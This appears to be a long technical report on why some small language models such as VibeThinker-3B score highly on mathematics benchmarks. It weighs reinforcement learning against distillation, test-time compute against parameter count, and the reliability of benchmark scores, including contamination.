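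A model given hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To test for luck, Yue and colleagues checked the models' solutions by hand on the AIME 2024 problems that the models solved least often. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of the six. This is evidence against pure luck, but it comes from very few problems.

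In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning in each solution as well as the final answer. By this stricter standard, a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. The result depends on an 8B model's judgement, although the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

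Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so it earns a higher reward on average. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones end in the right answer. The overall success rate is then 26%, and the average advantage under GRPO is +1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for flawed ones, so training favours the sound ones. This argument applies only if the model already produces some sound solutions, so it leaves open whether training can create them in a model that produces none.

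Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovers strategies that base models do not reach even with extensive sampling. A follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports that its model improved on its starting point, DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, by an average of 15.7% on mathematics. These gains are much smaller than VibeThinker's. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, the ProRL model scores 33.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 22.7 for the distilled model and 74.4 for VibeThinker-1.5B.

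Several 2026 experiments support Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary, shorter training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19. The researchers therefore cancelled a longer run, but they note that they did not test ProRL's method. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training enabled a 1.5B model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The same study did find modest but real improvements in reasoning after much longer training.

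*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small model may need only small changes to improve. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised the score to 18.4, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

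The base model could evidently write most of a solution once inserted tokens steered it at the right moments. But each inserted token also changes what the base model writes next, and its solutions became almost twice as long. The inserted tokens, though only four per cent of the total, can therefore affect much more than four per cent of a solution.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple steps more reliable, so that a model can combine them. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps and training raises the success rate of each from 60% to 90%. The chance of a correct solution rises from 0.004% to 12%. Even with 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would have less than a 4% chance of solving the problem. This would probably count as a new ability on a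 pass@k test, although the untrained model could already do every step.

Results also vary with the starting model and the choice of problems. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), apparent conflicts between results often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and that a planned curriculum can help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

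VibeThinker's training fits the view that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve and reinforcement learning makes it solve them more reliably. During supervised training, its developers chose copies of the model that produced varied correct solutions, then used reinforcement learning to improve single-attempt accuracy. Because the model had already learned from teacher models before reinforcement learning began, VibeThinker-3B's high scores do not show what reinforcement learning could have added if applied directly to the base model.

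### What is still unknown

Sebastian Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Sina Weibo did not publish controlled tests of every training stage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the weighting formula, the self-distillation and the synthetic problems each contributed to VibeThinker-3B. The stage-by-stage scores for Phi-4-Mini suggest that distillation produced most of the improvement, but VibeThinker-3B had a different base model and far more elaborate reinforcement learning.

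Raschka also notes that the developers don't report the total computing time or a full breakdown of costs. The $7,800 figure is for the 1.5B model and is a poor guide to the cost of the 3B model, which went through more stages and generated longer answers during training.

It is also unclear what the same training would do for a larger model. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 were trained differently from VibeThinker-3B, so its scores show that better training can make up for a very large difference in size on these tests, but not that size stops mattering when the training is the same. Testing that would require training a 30B or 300B model on the same problems and solutions.

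The teachers' contribution is the hardest to assess. Xu and colleagues describe them only as strong models and do not report how scores change with weaker ones. DeepSeek's 32B experiment suggests that VibeThinker-3B would have done much worse without teachers. If the teachers were much larger than 3B, as seems likely, its scores show that a 3B model can reach this level of mathematical skill once it has larger models' solutions to learn from.

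## How much do longer answers make up for fewer parameters?

A small model can write a much longer answer than a large one and still do less computation. By a common estimate, a 50,000-token answer from VibeThinker-3B takes about a fifth as many arithmetic operations as a 20,000-token answer from DeepSeek V3.2. The extra computation from a longer answer helps most on problems the small model solves some of the time, and very little on those it almost never solves.

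### Two ways to spend computation

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it by writing out more steps, which lets it keep intermediate results, try another method or correct a mistake.

The other way is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and then choose one of its answers. A majority vote picks the most common answer. Best-of-N uses a verifier, usually a second model trained to judge solutions, and picks the solution with the highest score.

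A vote over many attempts works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always be right. But if the model is right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 40% of the time, more attempts make the result worse.

Mathematics suits both methods because a contest answer is usually a number, which makes votes easy to count, and a reader can often find a wrong step without solving the whole problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a small model with more thinking is most likely to beat a larger one on hard problems with verifiable answers, because open-ended tasks may have no easy way to check an answer. In real use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so either method can pick a wrong attempt, even in mathematics.

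### What an answer costs

The usual estimate of the cost of an answer is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If VibeThinker-3B writes 50,000 tokens, that takes 2 × 3 billion × 50,000, or 3×10^14 operations. DeepSeek V3.2 has 37B active parameters, so a 20,000-token answer requires about 1.5×10^15. Thirty-two attempts by the small model would take about 10^16 operations, more than six times as many as the large model's single answer.

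Those token counts are assumptions, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports measured counts for the large model. The model used 16,000 output tokens on AIME 2025 and 19,000 on HMMT February 2025, which took 1.2×10^15 and 1.4×10^15 operations. Xu and colleagues give no average length for VibeThinker-3B, but they recommend a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for problems harder than the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even 100,000 tokens would take VibeThinker-3B only 6×10^14 operations, half of what DeepSeek-V3.2 used on AIME.

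The formula leaves out part of the work of attention. That part grows with the square of the answer's length, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, estimate that it rises from about 12% of all operations at 4,000 tokens to over half at 32,000. For a long answer to a short question, their formula adds roughly

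2 × layers × width × tokens²

where the width is the length of the vector that represents each token. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers and a width of 2,048, so a 50,000-token answer needs another 3.7×10^14 operations. That more than doubles its cost, to 6.7×10^14, and raises the cost of 32 attempts to about 2×10^16. DeepSeek V3.2 has attention costs too, so the comparison does not shift against the small model by the full amount.

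### Do small models write longer answers?

Small models write longer answers than large ones in some tests and shorter answers in others. In *Formula-One Prompting* (2026), Qwen3-30B averaged 13,980 tokens per problem on a set of olympiad problems, and Qwen3-235B averaged 16,849. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned the 4B and 14B Qwen3 base models in the same way on complex solutions. On AIME 2024, the 4B model wrote 19,349 tokens per answer and the 14B model wrote 12,705. With a different training loss, the 4B model wrote 12,524 and the 14B model wrote 14,752.

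A model's training seems to affect the length of its answers at least as much as its size does. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B used 98 million tokens to complete the firm's general index and scored 42, while Gemma 4 31B used 39 million and scored 39. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes a retrained version of Inkling 2 Mini that used 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens across nine benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. A long answer can therefore include many tokens that don't improve accuracy.

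The Artificial Analysis figures also include a fairly clean case of extra tokens making up for fewer active parameters. Qwen3.5-27B scores 37 without long reasoning, using 25 million tokens. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 3B active parameters, also scores 37, but with long reasoning and 100 million tokens. By the simple formula, the dense 27B model needs 1.35×10^18 operations and the MoE model 6×10^17, less than half as many, though the MoE model has more total parameters.

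Large models also benefit from longer answers. DeepSeek trained a variant of V3.2, called V3.2-Speciale, with looser length limits than the standard model. On HMMT February 2025, the variant used 27,000 tokens and scored 99.2, while the standard model used 19,000 and scored 92.5. Longer answers can close the gap between a small model and a large one only if the small model gains more from them.

### Claim-level assessment

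VibeThinker-3B's highest scores come from a more elaborate kind of voting, which Xu and colleagues call claim-level reliability assessment. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem. From each attempt it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends, then tries to prove or disprove each claim. A claim that survives gets a 1 and one that fails gets a 0. The reliability of attempt k is

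r_k = (share of its five claims that survive)^5

An attempt with no failed claims has a reliability of 1. One failed claim lowers it to 0.8^5, or 0.33, and two lower it to 0.08. Each answer's score is the sum of the reliabilities of the attempts that reached it, and the answer with the highest score wins. An answer reached by one attempt with no failed claims therefore beats an answer reached by ten attempts with two failed claims each.

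| Benchmark | One attempt | With claim-level assessment | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 62% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 49% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 57% |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 87% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 9% |

BruMO is a mathematics contest held at Brown University. The method removes about half or more of the errors on the four school and university contests, but less than a fifth of those on olympiad problems. It removes an even smaller share on GPQA Diamond, where many errors probably come from missing knowledge.

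Xu and colleagues do not report a plain majority vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is unclear how much the claim checks add. They also don't report the total number of tokens. Checking five short claims takes less compute than rereading a whole solution, but the 32 attempts alone take several times as much compute as one answer from DeepSeek V3.2.

### Small models with search against larger models

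Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether a developer should use a fixed amount of computation for a larger model or for more work on each answer. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 test problems from MATH. In one method, a verifier scored each step of a solution and guided a search for better ones. In the other, a specially trained model revised its own answers. This model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers used a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

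"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" sorted problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best strategy for each level. This approach matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token and answering costs 2, so a model M times larger costs M times as much at both stages. If the small model spends the whole difference on its answers, it can multiply its computation per answer by

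M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the multiplier is about 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22. A model that will answer few questions can therefore spend far more on each one.

The small model generally scored higher on easy and medium problems or when R was low, and the larger model generally scored higher on the hardest problems or when R was high. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty and gives the larger model only one attempt.

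*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with open-weight models and several verifiers of 1.5B to 72B parameters. The table gives the paper's MATH-500 scores for the Qwen2.5 family. The last column shows scores with the best combination of search method and verifier.

| Qwen2.5 model | One answer | Majority vote | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
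| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Search narrows the gap between the smallest and largest models from 52 points with one answer to 15, so test-time compute can greatly weaken the link between size and accuracy. Part of the narrowing comes from the ceiling on scores, which leaves the largest model less room to improve. Another part may come from the verifier, because a 0.5B model guided by a 72B verifier relies on far more than 0.5B parameters. For the 7B model, replacing a 7B verifier with a 72B one raised the score from 88.0 to 91.0.

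With search, small Llama models outscored Llama-3.1-405B in three comparisons, but two of those wins were by only a few problems. Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.6 on MATH-500 and 30.0 on AIME 2024, while the 405B model, giving one answer per problem, scored 71.4 and 23.3. The AIME difference is two problems out of 30. The 1B model beat the 405B on MATH-500 by 72.2 to 71.4, or four problems out of 500, after the researchers raised its budget to 512. With that budget, it scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024.

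A bigger problem is that the 3B model may use more compute than the 405B. Liu and colleagues report 3.07×10^17 operations for inference with the 3B model and 4.25×10^17 with the 405B, but they don't say whether the 3B figure includes the verifier. If it doesn't, a 7B verifier that read every token once would raise the total to about 10^18, more than twice the 405B's.

They also report that DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, using search, beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 by 83.3 to 79.8 with a fifth of the inference computation (8.15×10^17 operations against 4.03×10^18). But their figures count all 671B of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, although it uses only 37B per token. Counting only those 37B lowers DeepSeek-R1's total to about 2.2×10^17 operations, so the 7B model used almost four times as much computation.

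Search was also a poor substitute for training on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B with the 72B verifier scored 36.7 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 63.3 with a single long answer.

### What newer studies change

Later studies cover more models and count more of the resources used. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared test-time scaling methods on eight open-weight models with 7B to 235B parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens. No method was always best, but for each type of model, the best achievable accuracy rose with the compute budget.

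Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open-weight models on five benchmarks and counted attention in the compute used. By writing longer answers, models with 1B to 8B parameters often matched models with around 30B and still used less compute. But some of these pairs differ in training as well as answer length. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 76.7 on AIME 2025 and Gemma 3 27B scored 26.7, but only the Qwen model was tuned for reasoning.

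GPT-OSS-20B allows a cleaner test, because its reasoning effort can be changed without changing its weights. On AIME 2025, it scored 43.3 at low effort, 56.6 at medium and 80.0 at high. On GSM8K, it scored 92.2, 93.4 and 92.9, so longer reasoning made almost no difference on easy problems. Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models they evaluated used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones, so a long answer is often a sign that a model is having trouble with the problem.

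The strongest challenge to small models comes from Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, who argue that counting operations alone makes them look too cheap. A model stores data about every earlier token in a cache, and has to read the cache again for each new token. On modern chips, this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a short question and a long answer, their cost formula is approximately

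cost ≈ 2PL + (r + I)DL²

P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and D is the cache size per token. The constant r depends on the design of the attention layers. I is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one unit of data.

As models get larger, the cache needed for a given number of tokens grows much more slowly than the parameter count. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5 GB cache, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB. When Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on AIME 2024 using equal computing resources, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even when those resources were limited. They recommend increasing model size to about 14B before using more resources for longer answers or more attempts.

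That threshold varies between models and depends on cache design. It was about 7B for DeepSeek's distilled models. VibeThinker-3B stores unusually little per token, so its cache for 32,000 tokens takes about 1.2 GB, a third of what Qwen3-0.6B needs. The formula also assumes a busy server that reads the weights once for many users. On a laptop with one user, reading the weights is a large part of the work, which favours small models.

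The method that uses the fewest tokens is not always the fastest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer working needed fewer tokens than voting to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500, but voting could be 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

### Problems that more attempts do not solve

Repeated attempts become a poor bargain as problems get harder. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) models accuracy as falling exponentially with a problem's complexity κ:

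accuracy ≈ exp(−λκ)

where λ depends on the model. Suppose that λ is twice as large for a small model as for a large one. The small model's success rate is then the square of the large model's. With 3B and 37B active parameters and answers of equal length, the small model gets about 12 attempts for the price of one. The last column assumes a perfect verifier.

| Large model, one attempt | Small model, one attempt | Small model, 12 attempts |
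|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 97% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The small model does much better on the first problem, about as well on the second and much worse on the third. The factor of two is invented, but the pattern matches what Snell and colleagues found, including that extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems.

Extra attempts help less when a real verifier has to choose the final answer. Liu and colleagues allowed two 7B–8B models more attempts on AIME 2024. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose a lot, but the share with a correct final choice rose only moderately. The 1B Llama model's score fell from 16.7 to 10.0 when its budget rose to 512.

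It is hard to show that a model can never solve a problem, because even 512 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. In practice, a success rate that low is hardly more useful than zero, because such a rare correct answer will lose any vote and a verifier can easily miss it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing models at the same parameter count makes sense when memory is the limit, as on a phone. VibeThinker-3B with claim-level assessment still counts as a 3B system by this standard because the same model checks its claims, but a 3B model with a 72B verifier does not, because the verifier also has to fit in memory.

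Comparing models at the same number of tokens favours large models, since DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 12 times as many operations per token as VibeThinker-3B, before counting attention. The best way to judge whether longer answers can replace parameters is to give both models the same total computation, including attention, failed attempts and any verifier, and let each use it as well as it can. A developer who has yet to train either model should also count the computation used for training, as Snell and colleagues did.

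On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B's single-attempt score comes close to passing this test, since it matches DeepSeek V3.2's score and probably takes less compute. Its score of 97.1 with claim-level assessment does not, because it uses 32 attempts, and DeepSeek V3.2 could make about eight attempts of 16,000 tokens each with the same compute. Xu and colleagues do not report what DeepSeek V3.2 would score with a vote over eight attempts.

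## Can the small models' scores be trusted?

The scores are reliable enough to show that some small models do much better than their size suggests, but not to rank models that are a few points apart. A high score can come partly from luck, from test problems that were in the training data, or from training aimed at one style of test. The evidence is weakest for VibeThinker-3B, the most striking exception, because nobody outside Sina Weibo seems to have published a benchmark test of it.

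### How much could be luck?

Both the random choice of tokens and the choice of problems make a score uncertain. If a model attempts each of n problems K times, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √(V/n + W/(nK))

V is the variance of the model's success rate across problems. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a single problem. More attempts shrink only the second term.

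If VibeThinker-3B always solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2026 and solved each of the other three 43% of the time, its average would be 94.3, the score that Xu and colleagues report. The variance in solve rate between problems (V) would be 0.029, and the average variance between attempts at the same problem (W) would be 0.025. Random token sampling would then contribute a standard error of 2.9 points with one attempt per problem, but only 0.4 with the 64 attempts they used. The choice of problems would contribute 3.1 points in both cases. This error is largest when a model solves each problem either nearly always or almost never, which gives √(0.943 × 0.057 / 30), or 4.2 points. For the score of 76.4 on the 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, the same formula gives 2.1 points.

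DeepSeek V3.2's 1.9-point lead over VibeThinker-3B on IMO-AnswerBench has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. VibeThinker-3B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B is more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

Luck inflates scores more when developers try many versions of a model and publish the best. The best of ten equally good versions will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. If each version gets one run and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, the published score will be almost 8 points too high on average. Averaging each version's score over many runs removes most of this effect.

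### Seeds, settings and hardware

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5B or 7B parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Scores for the same model differed by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 points on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the contests that lead to AIME.

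Other details of the set-up also changed scores, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved some scores by up to 15 points. Across five computer clusters with different chips, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and up to 6 for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. Switching between two testing programs left one model's score at 26.6 but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7. Scores also fell when the testers cut answers short or left out the standard formatting that a chat model expects around a question.

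Scores collected from different sources can differ by more than 10 points even when the model's weights are the same. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B scored 80.0 on AIME 2025 in the tests by Prucs and colleagues and 89.2 in those by *MathArena*, while Xu and colleagues list it at 91.7.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small exams, and VibeThinker-3B had 64. But its rivals' scores did not come from the same set-up. Some, such as GLM-4.5-Air's on three contests, exactly match the figures published by MathArena, which makes only four attempts at each problem. A difference of a few points between VibeThinker-3B and a rival could therefore come from the testing alone.

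### Which gains survive a retest?

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under one set-up, with ten runs on each AIME. DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model scored 28.7 on AIME 2024, almost the same as the 28.9 DeepSeek had reported. The 7B version scored 52.3, against a reported 55.5. Several models that other groups had trained further scored much lower than those groups had reported.

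The table shows how much each model gained over its starting model in these retests. The standard error of a gain is typically about 2 points.

| Model | Starting model | Added training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
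| STILL-3 | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Open-RS2 | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distillation | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distillation | 40.7 | 33.7 |

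Most of the gains from reinforcement learning shrink or vanish on AIME 2025, while the gains from distillation largely hold. AIME 2025 was harder for these models than AIME 2024, which would shrink any gain somewhat, but not enough to explain LIMR's result. LIMR improved by 0.53 in log-odds on AIME 2024. The same improvement on AIME 2025 would have raised its score from 8.7% to about 14%, but it scored 7.8%.

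This somewhat supports the scores of VibeThinker-3B, which was trained on stronger models' solutions before any reinforcement learning. It is also evidence against judging a training method by its AIME 2024 score.

### Had Qwen's models seen the problems?

LIMR and Oat-Zero both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and there is direct evidence that this model had seen some of the AIME 2024 problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a benchmark problem and checked whether they could continue it word for word. A model that has never met the problem should almost never manage this. These are the percentages of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text:

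| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, before the last two sets existed. They cannot complete problems from those sets, as we would expect if they had completed the earlier ones from memory.

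Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each one, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. The 60% test is more convincing than the 80% test, because even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text, presumably because contest questions often end in a stock phrase.

The test shows that the model had already seen the problems, but not how many points that added to its score. A model may remember a question's wording and still have to work out the answer. On AIME 2024, a score of 20% means six problems solved, and LIMR's 10-point gain means three more.

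These results matter for the exceptions because many of them start from Qwen2.5, including both VibeThinker models and four of DeepSeek's six distilled ones. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the base of VibeThinker-3B, but it belongs to the same generation. High scores on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 are weak evidence for any of these models. Scores on later contests are more reliable, but developers can still include problems from those contests in post-training.

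The most important exceptions don't depend on AIME 2024. VibeThinker-1.5B scores about 6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 scores almost 10 points lower, so the small model's lead is larger on the newer exam. VibeThinker-3B's main scores all come from 2025 and 2026 contests and from IMO-AnswerBench, which uses altered olympiad problems.

### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

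Reinforcement learning should work only if the rewards go to good answers. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen models improved even when the rewards didn't favor good answers, and Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. In one version, a coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward. In another, an answer earned a reward only if it matched a common wrong answer. Both versions noticeably raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which eventually got worse.

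Much of the gain came from recovering performance lost to formatting. Qwen's base model scores far higher without the chat formatting used in the experiment, and training mostly brought its score back up to that level.

GRPO's limit on each update explains the rest. It typically discourages training from changing a token's probability by more than 20% of its old value. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections at the two ends cancel out under random rewards. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper one is 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Training can then push the token back up but never down. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely, including the tokens of any answer the model has memorised.

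To test whether memory was the cause, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each one combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in a calculation of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. Exact answers were often long decimals, so they gave partial credit for coming close. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was approximately

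r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

An answer of 10.5 to a problem whose correct value is 10 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.725. With rewards computed this way, the model improved steadily, and its typical answer became better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems and almost none on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones caused performance to collapse.

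Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. Shao and colleagues proposed instead that random rewards bring out useful habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The arithmetic test doesn't fully rule that out, because long sums differ from MATH problems in much more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New problems in the style of MATH would be a better control. Still, the arithmetic test, the completion test and the retests on AIME 2025 together make a strong case for memory.

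Reinforcement learning with correct rewards clearly worked in the arithmetic experiment, so these results don't show that it is useless. But a Qwen model's higher score on an old benchmark may be weak evidence of how well its training worked.

### Results on new contests

*MathArena* guards against contamination by using new contests. Its researchers copy the problems as soon as a contest is public, usually run the models within hours or days, and use the settings that each developer recommends. A program compares the final answers with the official ones, a language model checks the program's decisions, and people settle any disagreement. The leaderboard marks every model that was released after the contest.

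The researchers looked for contamination in older exams by comparing models with people. If a model outperforms the same share of human contestants in two years, its score should change only as much as the human scores do. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher in 2024 than their 2025 results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher than predicted, so its AIME 2024 score of 50.0 is almost no evidence of its ability. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less well-known contest.

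New contests are not entirely free of contamination either. The researchers found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and one from HMMT, had already appeared online in a similar form. They judged the effect on the overall results negligible, since most of these were among the easier problems.

MathArena's 2025 scores allow a comparison of open-weight models of different sizes. CMIMC is a contest held at Carnegie Mellon University.

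| Model | Total parameters | AIME | HMMT | BruMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 89.2 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 80.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 83.3 | 69.2 | 90.0 | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671B | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 88.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B nearly ties with DeepSeek on AIME but trails it by 15 points on HMMT and 8 points on average. AIME alone greatly understates the gap between the small model and the large one.

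MathArena gives a margin of error of ±3.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B's average, but that calculation treats four answers to the same problem as answers to four different problems. If we count only the 130 problems, the margin could be as wide as ±6.8 points. All four models also came out after these contests, so they may have trained on the problems, which MathArena's method was meant to rule out.

The AIME scores that Xu and colleagues collected allow a cleaner check. Ten of the open-weight models, with 3B to 30B parameters, came out in 2025, so nobody could have trained them on the February 2026 exam. They average 73.3 on AIME 2025 and 74.2 on AIME 2026. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one of the best for its size, scores 81.3 and 79.0. Three models above 100B that also came out before the 2026 exam scored 0.3 points lower on it, on average, than on the 2025 exam. An easier exam in 2026 could hide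 a small drop, but there is no sign that small models as a group owe their scores to leaked problems.

Results from the Korean exam that Pyeon and colleagues used within hours of its publication support the same conclusion, since GPT-OSS-20B did as well on it as much larger models. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* (2026) lists 71.6 for ZAYA1-8B, a mixture-of-experts model with 8B total parameters, and 79.3 for Qwen3-Next, which has 80B. This comparison adds little evidence because the site only collects scores and, with 33 problems, each score has a standard error of up to 8 points.

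*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena retired its contest benchmarks because of saturation and contamination, and now draws problems from recent research papers. In one test the model must give a final answer, in another it is told to prove a claim that is actually false, and in a third it must write a proof that the program Lean can check. The first two tests get new problems nearly every month. The researchers report that models do about equally well on editions from before and after the models' release, as expected if contamination is low.

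| Model | Expected overall score | Final answers, October 2026 | False claims, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 80.6 | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 54.3 | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 (open-weight) | 40.5 | 38.3 | 49.7 |

A model that always declined to prove the false claims would score 66.7 on that test, and no open-weight model beats this.

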